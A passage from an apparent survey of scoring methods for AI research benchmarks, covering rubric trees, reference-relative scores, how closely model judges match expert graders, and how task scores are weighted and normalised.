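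Each rubric is a tree whose top node is the goal of reproducing the paper's main contributions. The next level might list the individual contributions, and lower levels divide them into smaller requirements until each is something an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The judge marks only these final requirements, as pass or fail. A parent's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and repeating this calculation up the tree gives the task score. The researchers spent several weeks on each rubric, writing it with one of the paper's original authors. The 20 trees contain 8,316 final requirements in total.

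Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 2 and 1. The first has two final requirements and the second has ten, and requirements within the same contribution have equal weights. Each requirement in the first contribution is worth 2/3 × 1/2, or a third of the task score, and each one in the second is worth 1/3 × 1/10, or a thirtieth. An agent that satisfies one requirement in the first contribution and all ten in the second scores 67%. As with the section averages that Huang and colleagues use, dividing a contribution into more requirements does not increase its share of the score.

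The partial credit comes from checking different stages of the same experiment. Some requirements ask whether the code appears correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results matched the paper's. An agent that writes sound code but never runs it can still earn credit for the code. Scores depend heavily on which stages are counted. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a cheaper version that checks only the code. Starace and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated, so the cheaper version is a poor substitute for the full one.

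The judge, o3-mini, grades each final requirement separately. Its macro F1 against human grades on five papers was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. Using it to grade one submission cost about $66, while grading by an expert takes tens of hours. The weights reflect each requirement's importance relative to its neighbours, not its difficulty, so an agent can earn many points for important but easy work.

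### Scores relative to a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets 100 report-writing tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Experts wrote the tasks, but the judge writes the rubric for each one under four fixed headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The judge proposes weights for the headings several times, and the benchmark uses the average. The judge then writes weighted criteria under each heading.

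In early tests, models gave uniformly high scores to reports that they graded alone. Du and colleagues therefore had the judge grade each report together with a reference report on the same task. The final score is:

score = 100 × report's points / (report's points + reference's points)

A score of 50 means that the report earned as many points as the reference. If the reference earns 8 points out of a possible 10, a report that earns 4 scores 33.3 and one that earns 9 scores 52.9. The formula gives good reports similar scores. In this example, even a perfect report scores only 55.6.

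Dividing the score by 100 minus the score gives the ratio of the report's points to the reference's. In the original results, Gemini Deep Research scored 48.88 and OpenAI Deep Research scored 46.98, a difference of about 4%. Those scores correspond to roughly 96% and 89% of the reference's points, so the difference in points was about 7%. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences between scores, but proportional differences understate the gap in points unless readers convert the scores first.

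Sharma and colleagues found that research agents fall well short of their rubrics, and they cite leading systems' scores of below 50% on DeepResearch Bench as support. The two results are not comparable, because a ResearchRubrics score of 50% means an answer earned half the possible points, while a DeepResearch Bench score just below 50 means it was slightly worse than the reference, however good the reference was.

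The reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research in April 2025, so Gemini's score was largely a comparison of Gemini with itself. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same company. Sharma and colleagues also object that the criteria and references both come from models, which leaves little human control over what counts as a good report. The references have stayed in use as systems have improved. In an example in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a report on how wealthy governments invest scores 55.34, meaning it earned about 24% more points than the reference. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation from September 2026 that used the original reference reports with GPT-5.5 as judge. The scores from that evaluation use the same formula as those from 2025, but a difference between them could come from the change of judge.

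*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written references for tasks such as summarising a legal case. A model extracts the part of the answer that covers each item on a checklist, and the judge compares it with the same part of the reference. Recall is the share of items on which the answer contains everything in the reference, and precision is the share on which the reference contains everything in the answer. The best model in 2025 had an F1 of only 26.8%, although models could address more than 67% of the required items. They often covered the right subject but got the content wrong. The method suits a legal summary, where the relevant facts are fixed. On an open-ended research question, it would lower an answer's precision for making a true and useful point that the reference left out.

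### Hundred-point rubrics

*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines rubric scores with separate checks on sources. It has 40 public report-writing tasks in finance, half in English and half in Chinese. Financial experts drafted a 100-point rubric for each task, GPT-5.4 refined it, and at least three other experts reviewed the result.

One rubric for a report on how banks use digital tools to win and keep customers has 12 parts, worth between 5 and 10 points each. In the first, a report gets 9 or 10 points for describing a complete process that a bank could carry out, 6 to 8 for one that is largely complete but lacks detail, and 0 to 5 for a list of disconnected concepts. For each part, the judge must find the relevant text, identify its shortcomings, choose one of the described levels and then choose a score within it, so each part is still graded holistically, on a smaller scale.

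Graders can disagree even when they use a fine scale. When financial experts scored the same reports, their scores differed by an average of 15.36 points out of 100, even after the researchers had excluded the cases with the least agreement.

The final score for a report gives 80% of the weight to the rubric, 10% to whether the cited pages support its statements, and 10% to whether its sources are authoritative and recent. These are some of the English results:

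| System | Rubric | Citations | Sources | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 78.55 | 74.47 | 15.49 | 71.84 |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.23 | – | – | 65.79 |
| Gemini deep research | 72.23 | 56.94 | 12.86 | 64.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.63 | – | – | 63.71 |

OpenAI's agent came first overall but seventh on the rubric. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a model use search and other tools, had the best rubric score. Much of the difference comes from missing scores, shown as dashes. A system with no score for citations or sources gets a final score of 80% of its rubric score, so the missing scores count as zero and the system can get at most 80 out of 100.

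Penalising a financial report with no checkable sources is reasonable, but the treatment of missing scores decided which system ranked first. A reader who saw only the final column might conclude that OpenAI's agent wrote the best analysis, although six other systems had higher rubric scores.

### Overlapping criteria

Adding up verdicts counts a strength or weakness twice if two criteria cover it. Wang and colleagues asked their question writers to make rubric items independent, but this is difficult when later steps in a solution depend on earlier ones. Their physics rubric gives one point for an equation describing waves in a plasma, one for simplifying it for a cold plasma, and one for a correction due to heat. A system that gets the first equation wrong will probably lose the other points too. In the chemistry rubric, one item covers why the polymer accepts electrons easily, another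 covers the consequences, and an item on the work's significance covers the same property again.

Two criteria that always pass or fail together act like a single criterion with their combined weight. A rubric with 26 criteria may therefore contain far fewer than 26 separate pieces of information. Designers can look for overlap by checking which criteria tend to pass together across many answers. But two unrelated criteria can also pass together if strong systems meet both and weak systems meet neither. Comparing answers from systems of similar ability would reduce that problem.

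Merging similar criteria, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes the clearest repetition. Steps that depend on earlier ones are harder to handle. A judge could give credit for a later step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, as mathematics teachers often do, but the rubric would have to allow it. The physics rubric requires particular equations, so sound reasoning from a wrong starting point would probably earn little credit.

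### Arbitrary weights

Experts can agree that one requirement matters more than another without knowing whether it deserves 4 points or 5. Suppose a rubric has three requirements weighted 5, 3 and 2. Answer A meets only the first and Answer B meets only the other two, so both score 50%. Raising the second weight to 4 would put Answer B ahead by 55% to 45%, while lowering it to 2 would put Answer A ahead by 56% to 44%.

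Any single weight matters less in a rubric with 26 criteria, but a consistent habit in weighting can still favour one type of system. If the writers usually give criteria about references a weight of 1, an agent that writes good analysis with poor citations will score higher than it would if the usual weight were 3. The number of criteria also matters, because five criteria about references with a weight of 1 each count as much as one essential requirement with a weight of 5.

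Designers can test how much the results depend on these choices by recalculating the scores with equal weights, or many times with the weights randomly changed by a point or so. This takes little extra work because they already have the judge's verdicts. If the order of two systems keeps changing, the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either of them.

### Answers that nobody foresaw

Rubric writers have to anticipate good answers, which is hardest for the most open-ended questions. One item in the chemistry rubric gives a point for proposing that a base and an oxidant form a particular kind of complex, which then starts the reaction. An answer that proposes a different but workable mechanism would not earn that point. Under its instructions, the judge must treat the rubric as right even if it thinks the answer is correct and the rubric is wrong.

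Without that rule, judges could replace the experts' standards with their own, and the score would depend more on which judge the benchmark used. But the rule puts original answers at a disadvantage, and this problem should grow as systems get better at finding solutions that the question writers did not consider.

A broader criterion, such as one asking for a mechanism that is consistent with the weak base and accounts for the products, would let more good answers pass, but the judge would need to know enough chemistry to recognise them. Designers can also show the rubric writers some answers in advance. Zhao and colleagues gave their oncology fellows answers from four models. This may have alerted the fellows to points they would have missed, but it could also have drawn their attention towards whatever those models tended to write. After grading, experts can read a sample of answers that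 lost points, revise the rubric where an answer deserved credit, and regrade every system. The sample should include answers from all the systems, or the revisions will favour those whose answers the experts read.

Negative criteria have a similar gap, because they penalise only the errors that someone thought to list. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a mistake that rubrics often miss, in which Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about cancer treatment by describing Abraxane, a chemotherapy drug, as a targeted therapy. They therefore had two models check each factual claim in the answers, and counted a claim as an error only if both rejected it. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of the 22 models, at 82.3%, but it made factual errors more often than the company's other models.

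## How closely model judges match expert graders

Experts often give the same open-ended answer different scores, which limits how closely any judge can match them. A judge's agreement with experts therefore means little unless we also know how well the experts agree with each other. If two experts typically differ by 15 points out of 100, a judge that differs from each of them by 15 points is doing about as well as a third expert would. If the experts differ by only 3 points, the same judge is doing badly.

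### How far experts agree

The critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected are useful here because several experts separately rated some of the same critiques and then discussed their differences. The experts gave each critique seven ratings from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims the critique attacks were false. Strength is how well the critique refutes those claims. The other ratings cover correctness, clarity, focus on a single issue, "dead weight" (material that adds nothing to the argument) and overall quality.

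Strength and centrality are hard to separate. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, is a bad system because it fails a certain criterion. The critique proves the failure, but the criterion doesn't matter much. One expert might take the target to be the whole case for approval voting, and rate centrality 0.9 and strength 0.2. Another might take the target to be the narrower claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and rate centrality 0.2 and strength 0.9. The two experts appear to disagree seriously, but centrality times strength is 0.18 for both.

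Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product of centrality and strength, because it measures how much of the position the critique refutes. This largely resolves the disagreement in one case, where four experts rated a critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94. The expert who gave 0.94 also gave a low centrality, and the four products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34.

Two scoring functions measure how far a rater is from a reference expert. The first is a weighted average of the gaps between their ratings:

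loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead-weight gap + 0.05 × single-issue gap

If the reference expert rates the clarity below 0.5, the loss is just the average of the overall gap and the clarity gap, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably rate its strength. Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia illustrates the formula. Compared with the dataset's main rater, the model was 0.9 too high on both the overall rating and the product, and 1 too high on correctness. Its other ratings matched. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73.

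The second function, the weighted pairwise ranking error rate, measures only how well the judge orders critiques of the same position. If the expert rates two critiques at 0.45 and 0.43 and the judge reverses them, the loss is 0.02. The loss is half that if the judge ties them and zero if it orders them correctly. Reversing critiques that the expert rated at 0.9 and 0.1 would give a loss of 0.8. The function averages these losses over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

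Squared error, a more common measure, rewards judges for staying near the middle of the scale. Suppose experts rate every critique either 0 or 1, and a judge picks the right side 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.17 or 0.83, even though it picks the right side equally often. On the overall rating, only a few of the strongest models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3.

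The main rater rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and three other experts each rated more than a hundred of the same ones. The table compares their loss against the main rater's first ratings with that of GPT-5, the best of the models, on the same critiques:

| Second expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
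| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's loss was 28% to 50% larger than the second expert's, so most of its apparent error would have remained if another expert had done the grading instead.

To see how much of the disagreement was real, Cooper and colleagues had four experts rate 52 critiques, with two more rating some of them. The experts then discussed their ratings in meetings for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, never because others disagreed. Their average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The comparison favors the experts because the average included each expert's ratings but not GPT-5's.

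Large early disagreements most often came from different readings of a position or critique and different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Double-checking also helped. The main rater went back over most of the 52 before seeing anyone else's ratings, which cut the loss against the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Errors in the experts' first ratings also inflated GPT-5's measured loss, which was 0.206 against the main rater's first ratings and about a fifth lower, 0.169, against the group's final average. Benchmark designers who validate a model judge against one quick pass by one expert will probably underrate the judge.

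The experts still disagreed about some ratings after the meetings. One argument in the dataset proposes that the state make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. A critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 because they couldn't agree on how far the argument had already allowed for that objection. Such differences of interpretation caused more disagreement than differences in the experts' own philosophical views. All the raters worked on the same project and used the same detailed rubric, so experts with less in common would probably agree less.

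### How models did as raters

Cooper and colleagues compared models with the main rater on 856 pairs of critiques. GPT-5 had a ranking error of 0.080, a little under half the 0.173 for random ratings. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090 and GPT-4o scored 0.146, while GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance. Giving models extra time to reason made little difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, so current judges are probably closer to the experts.

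Which judge is better can depend on which of the two scoring functions is used. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than GPT-5 nano (0.118 versus 0.152) but a higher loss on the ratings (0.375 versus 0.312). A judge can put critiques in roughly the right order while scoring them too generously or too harshly. Such scoring errors are a bigger problem for a benchmark that reports absolute quality than for one that only compares systems.

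The way the researchers built the dataset could raise or lower the judges' scores. They added some model-written critiques because their best judges disagreed about them, which makes the task unusually hard for judges. But most model-written critiques are weak and most long critiques by the researchers are strong, so a judge could get many ratings right by recognising the style and ignoring the argument.

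### Grading with an official answer

Judges may agree more closely when they have something definite to check an answer against. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from physics to Chinese composition. Two of the cheaper current models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added a sheet of official answers and an empty one. The same two models, at the same three levels, then served as six judges. Each judge graded every sheet three times, giving 3,456 verdicts in total.

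Differences between the six models' answers explained 95.6% of the variance in their scores. Differences in the judges' overall strictness explained 0.2%, and most of the rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for one round of grading was 0.92. More expensive judges did not agree more closely. The two cheapest had an ICC of 0.91 with each other, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both at high effort.

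The 95.6% would probably be lower on a research benchmark. It includes differences between questions that were easy for every model and those that were hard for every model, which don't help compare the models. A quarter of the questions also had a single criterion with only two levels, and the judges rarely disagreed about those.

The study shows that the judges agreed with each other, but no human graded the answers, so the judges could all have made the same mistakes. The only check was the added sheets, where the judges gave the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% on average. They could therefore recognise both ends of the scale, but it is still unknown whether an examiner would have agreed with them about a half-right answer.

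Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the judges grade the same answers again. The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and effectively the same, 0.888, with the criteria removed but any official answer kept. Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by an average of 7 percentage points. The judges still separated the six models' answers as well as before on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but the spread between the models shrank to about a third of its previous size on questions that the judges could check only against the official answer.

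The last condition in Lin's study is the closest to research tasks, which often have no official answer. For example, there is none for a critique of utilitarianism or a plan for an experiment that nobody has run. Judges of such work have to rely on their own knowledge. In the study, a judge's reasoning effort also began to matter in this condition.

The result for criteria is harder to apply to research benchmarks, because their criteria often contain the answer. The FrontierScience chemistry rubric, for example, includes the mechanism that a solution should propose. Removing that criterion would remove the content that an official answer supplied in the exams, so the finding doesn't justify dropping criteria from research rubrics. Giving judges a reference answer for an open-ended task would probably make them agree more, but some of that agreement would be worthless, because they may all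 mark down a good plan that takes a different approach.

The judges barely distinguished the six models on the essay questions, which are the closest in the study to a long report. The models' scores stayed within about 4 percentage points of each other however much guidance the judges had. On the six questions without published criteria, most of them essays, the ICC was only 0.47. The judges' scores for a given answer were about as close together as on questions with detailed criteria, but the ICC was low because scores hardly differed between answers. The models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may have missed differences that only human graders could confirm.

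### Grading with a whole rubric or in pieces

At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared judges' scores with experts' scores on four sets of answers:

- 235 argumentative essays by school students
- 48 answers to questions about laboratory biology, which three biologists with doctorates graded
- 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software
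- 596 responses to harmful requests, on a scale of how far the model complied

The biology answers are the closest to research, but a small model, Mistral 7B, wrote all of them.

The researchers tried five ways of using a rubric. The simplest puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for a score. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The third asks about one required item at a time and adds up the verdicts. The fourth has a model split a general rubric into weighted subcriteria, and the fifth uses software to tune the prompt automatically. Both the weights and the tuning relied on artificial examples that models had written and graded. This table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale:

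| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| One item at a time | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Weighted subcriteria | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| Tuned prompt | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

The whole rubric did best or nearly best on all four and was also the cheapest method. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the judges with weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model called Prometheus, which also used the whole rubric. The reduction therefore reflects the better model and isn't evidence about which method is best.

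Some of the worst results seem to come from faults in one particular prompt. With the tuned prompt for the DNA logs, four judges all had the same error of 18.8%, probably because the prompt pushed them towards the same scores. A better prompt of the same type might have led to much lower errors.

The case against dividing a rubric is weaker for the biology questions, where experts had listed between 1 and 22 required items for each answer. Asking about one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and also helped the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole list, but with only 48 answers the differences could be due to chance. The subcriteria that did badly elsewhere came from a model that had to break up a general description of quality. ResearchRubrics and PaperBench use specific requirements that people wrote, so the study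 doesn't show that their judges would do better with a single prompt.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with a few non-experts. On the school essays, its scores were about 3 percentage points closer to the experts' scores than those of three administrative assistants were. On biology, they were 5 points closer than those of three research assistants with little training in the subject, but the gap shrank to 1.5 points, too small to rule out chance, after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders. A judge that does as well as a non-expert may still do worse than an expert. A designer can't tell whether an error of 12% is good without knowing how far one biologist's scores usually are from the other two's.

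### Answers of middling quality

An average error can also hide large differences between good, bad and middling answers. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, studied answers by 152 Israeli high-school students to two biology questions, about how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. The rubric listed ten things that an explanation should include, and one expert's verdicts served as the reference. The researchers counted how many of the ten verdicts each of the other graders got wrong. These are the averages for the smoking question:

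| Items correct, according to the expert | Second expert | Model trained on 669 answers | GPT-5.2 with ten examples per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on complete answers, but it got about three verdicts in ten wrong on answers with six items correct. The pattern was similar on the anaemia question. The second expert stayed within about half a verdict of the first on middling answers to both questions, so these answers could be graded consistently. However, the two experts had worked with the rubric before and knew how to treat borderline cases. More examples helped the models too. GPT-4o got 3.0 verdicts wrong on smoking answers with six items correct when it saw two examples for each item, compared with 2.4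 when it saw ten. The small model trained on hundreds of graded answers did even better in the middle of the range.

If a judge wrongly accepts one item and wrongly rejects another, the errors cancel out and the total score is still right. Three wrong verdicts could therefore move a ten-point score by either one point or three. Errors are less likely to cancel out if a judge is consistently lenient, but the study did not examine the direction of the errors.

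School biology answers are much shorter than research reports and their required content is fixed, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, it affects the comparisons that benchmark users care about most, because leading systems often score in the middle of the range, as the research agents in ResearchRubrics did. The experts who rated philosophical critiques also had some trouble there, occasionally finding no concrete reason for a gap of less than 0.3, though they could usually explain the difference between strength ratings of 0.01 and 0.1.

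A judge that accurately grades a mix of excellent and terrible answers may still be inaccurate on the answers of similar quality that decide a ranking. Designers can check for this by choosing validation answers from systems with similar scores, or by reporting the judge's error separately for low, medium and high scores.

### Approving a score and giving one

How good a judge looks also depends on how researchers ask people about its scores. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked the DeepResearch Bench judge on ten reports, five by their own research agent, DualGraph, and five by OpenAI's. Five people with research experience read each report, saw the judge's score and reasoning on every criterion, and marked them as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of the 1,270 responses, 97.5% were "reasonable". All five people approved the judge's score on 88.6% of the 254 criteria.

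These figures show that the judge rarely made a mistake obvious enough for readers to reject its score, but not that the five people would have given the same scores. Someone who would have given a section 6 out of 10 may find an 8 reasonable, especially after reading an argument for it. If a judge scored every criterion a point too high, readers might still accept its scores almost every time. Leading systems on DeepResearch Bench are often only a point or two apart out of 100, so errors that readers consider reasonable could still change the ranking.

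In a blind study, people grade the answers without seeing the judge's scores. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models read interviews with mathematics teachers and write one sentence on what the speaker meant by each remark. Four trained people rated 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three rating each sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, separately scored all the sentences on measures such as faithfulness and correctness.

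The people did not agree closely even with each other. The ICC for one person's ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the quality they were rating. Averaging three people's ratings raised it to 0.74 to 0.78. After the researchers converted the judge's scores to the same five-point scale, its averages for the five models differed from the human averages by 0.91 points, almost a quarter of the scale's range.

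Some mismatches on single sentences were much larger. When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this an average of 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said so. Another model interpreted a short reply about being a maths teacher as describing extensive experience in education. The judge gave that sentence 5, while the human raters gave it 2.22.

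The two studies used different tasks, judges and measures, so blinding can't explain the whole difference between their results. Researchers could measure the effect of blinding by having two groups of experts grade the same reports, with only one group seeing the judge's scores first. Without such a test, blind results are the better guide to how experts would grade on their own.

### Ranking systems and grading answers

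Researchers can measure agreement on single answers or on each system's average score, and agreement usually looks higher on the averages. Han and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.60 between the human and automated rankings of five models. People put GPT-5.1 first, while the judge put it third behind Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout. Both placed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R+ in the bottom two. With only five models, a correlation of 0.60 could easily arise by chance.

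The judge's coherence scores had a slightly higher correlation with the overall human ratings, 0.67, the strongest of any single measure. But they were almost useless for grading individual sentences, because the judge gave the top score to 59 of the 60 sentences that people also rated. The models' average coherence scores differed only because of a few low scores among the hundreds of sentences that people did not rate. Gemini had the lowest average, and many of its sentences were cut off, a fault that can be spotted without understanding the interview.

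A model judge can rank systems much as an expert does even if it can't tell which of a system's answers are better. Suppose five systems have true average scores of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and each writes 100 answers. Within each system, the expert's and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 15 points but are uncorrelated with each other. Each system's average has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so the expert and the judge will usually put the systems in the same order. The correlation between their system averages will be above 0.95, but the correlation across all 500 answers will be about 0.18.

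Such a judge could still rank these five systems soundly, but it could not help a researcher choose the best of several reports, find the tasks a system fails on, or train a model to write better answers. The judge may also be relying on a trait that correlates with quality in these systems, such as a polished style. A benchmark using it would then give too high a score to a new system with the same style but worse research, and researchers could not have detected this problem from the high correlation.

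The correlation across systems also depends on how much the systems differ. If the five true averages were 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, with the same judge, expert and number of answers, the correlation would typically fall to about 0.5. Many validation studies include some old or weak systems, which raises the correlation without showing that the judge can separate the best ones. A more useful test would compare the judge with experts on the leading systems alone, and report agreement on both individual answers and the ranking.

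## Combining scores across tasks, attempts and measures

The ranking of systems in a benchmark depends on how its designers combine the scores, even if every answer receives the score an expert would give it. The designers have to decide how much each task counts, how to compare tasks scored on different scales, and what to do with several measures of one answer or several attempts at one task.

### Counting tasks or counting criteria

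Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, a literature report graded on 40 equally weighted criteria and a critique graded on 10. System A meets 32 of the report's criteria and 4 of the critique's, while System B meets 26 and 7.

| System | Report | Critique | All criteria pooled | Tasks averaged equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 72% | 60% |
| B | 65% | 70% | 66% | 67.5% |

Pooling all 50 criteria into one checklist makes the report, which has 40 of them, count four times as much as the critique, which has 10. Averaging the two tasks' percentage scores instead weights the tasks equally, which puts B ahead.

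The pooled figure describes performance on a typical criterion, while the equal average describes performance on a typical task, which is usually what users care about. Pooling also gives more weight to tasks with more criteria, and the number of criteria may depend more on how finely someone divided the requirements than on how much the task matters. But equal weighting gives each verdict on a short rubric a lot of influence. Changing one verdict on the critique moves a system's equal average by 5 points, compared with 1.25 points for a verdict on the report.

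*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) weights tasks equally. The benchmark has 203 research tasks from work and everyday life, such as analysing a market or finding academic literature, with 4,014 pass/fail criteria in total, about 20 per task. The score for each task is the weighted share of its criteria that the report meets, and the benchmark score is the plain average over tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 56.1%.

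Weighting every task equally gives more weight to domains with more tasks. The smallest of LifeSearch's seven domains, everyday facts, has only nine tasks, or about 4% of the total. If each domain counted equally, those nine tasks would make up 14% of the score. Qwen3.8-Max leads DeepSeek-V4 Pro by 47.5% to 46.9% in the published results, but averaging their seven domain scores puts DeepSeek ahead by 47.3% to 47.2%.

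Some weighting rules are a compromise between the two kinds of average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used families of similar tasks, some much larger than others. It weighted each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 40 counts twice as much as a family of 10, rather than four times. If the invented benchmark weighted its criteria the same way, A and B would tie at 66.7%.

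Designers can also fit the weights to an outside standard. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each of about 21,000 questions from general benchmarks, none of them open-ended research tasks. Their standard was a ranking by a model trained to predict which answers people find helpful. For large models left out of the fitting, equal weights matched that ranking's order on 54% of pairs of models, and the learned weights matched it on 78%. With a different preference model as the standard, the figures were 48% and 62%. Fitted weights can therefore bring a benchmark closer to a chosen standard, but someone still has to show that the standard measures the right thing.

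### Putting tasks on a common scale

Rubric scores usually run from 0 to 100%, but some research tasks produce results in other units, such as a program's running time. Averaging the raw numbers lets the task with the largest numbers dominate. In *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), a paper on robot control, success means a score of about 12,000 on a reaching task and 700 on a walking task. Gaining about 1,200 points at reaching, a tenth of the success level, would raise a raw average more than going from zero to success at walking.

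The simplest way to put tasks on a common scale is to divide each score by the task's maximum. The scores can still be more spread out on some tasks than on others. If systems score between 85% and 90% on one task and between 20% and 80% on another, the second task will largely determine the overall ranking.

Some tasks have no fixed maximum, and dividing by the best score so far creates a further problem. In this invented example, B leads A until a third system, C, sets a new record on the second task:

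| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average before C | Average after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 70% | 60% |
| B | 5 | 10 | 75% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 20 | – | 55% |

The results of A and B haven't changed. C's record halves the value of every point on Task 2, where B had its advantage.

Fixed reference points avoid this. RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, contains seven machine-learning engineering tasks that take about eight hours each. An agent begins with a working but weak solution, which counts as 0, and a strong reference solution counts as 1. The formula is:

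normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 40, a program that takes 55 seconds scores (55 − 100) / (40 − 100), or 0.75. One that takes 25 seconds scores 1.25. The score is proportional to the seconds saved, even though the first 30 seconds may be much easier to save than the next 30. To grade each RE-Bench run as a pass or fail, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

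A task can dominate this kind of average if its starting and reference results are close together. Suppose one task starts at 80% accuracy and has a reference of 81%. A system that reaches 84% scores 4. If it scores 0 on three other tasks, its average is 1.0, higher than that of a system that scores 0.9 on all four.

To prevent this, *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning machine-learning models, keeps each task score between −1 and 1. That limit would cut the first system's average to 0.25. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, keeps its scores for improving a design between 0 and 1, so an agent that makes a design worse gets the same score as one that leaves it alone. Both limits also hide any improvement beyond the reference. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), on agents that search for good settings by trial and error, uses a gentler limit on some tasks,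 where matching the reference earns 0.6 and better results approach 1 without reaching it.

Leaving scores uncapped makes sense when systems often beat the reference, but the reference may then need to change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did not cap scores, and replaced the upper reference with stronger models as development went on. It compares averages only when they were calculated with the same references, because a higher reference on one task makes every gain on that task count for less and can change how systems rank even when their results haven't changed.

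Another approach is to standardise each task's scores by subtracting the average across all systems and dividing by the standard deviation. Every task then has the same spread, even if the original differences were trivial. If three systems score 60, 61 and 62 on one task and 30, 50 and 70 on another, both sets become −1, 0 and 1, so a one-point gap that may be grading noise counts as much as a 20-point gap.

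Adding a new system can change the order of the existing ones here too. Suppose system A leads system B by 10 points on one task and trails by 8 on another, and the standard deviation on both tasks is 10. A is ahead overall because it leads by 1.0 standard deviations and trails by 0.8. If a very weak newcomer raises the standard deviation on the first task to 20, A's lead there shrinks to 0.5 and B moves ahead. *DrugSAGE* (2026), which describes an agent for drug discovery, replaces the average with the median and the standard deviation with the typical distance from the median, because a single extreme result has little effect on either. It then limits the standardised scores so that no task can contribute too much.

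### Ranks and win rates

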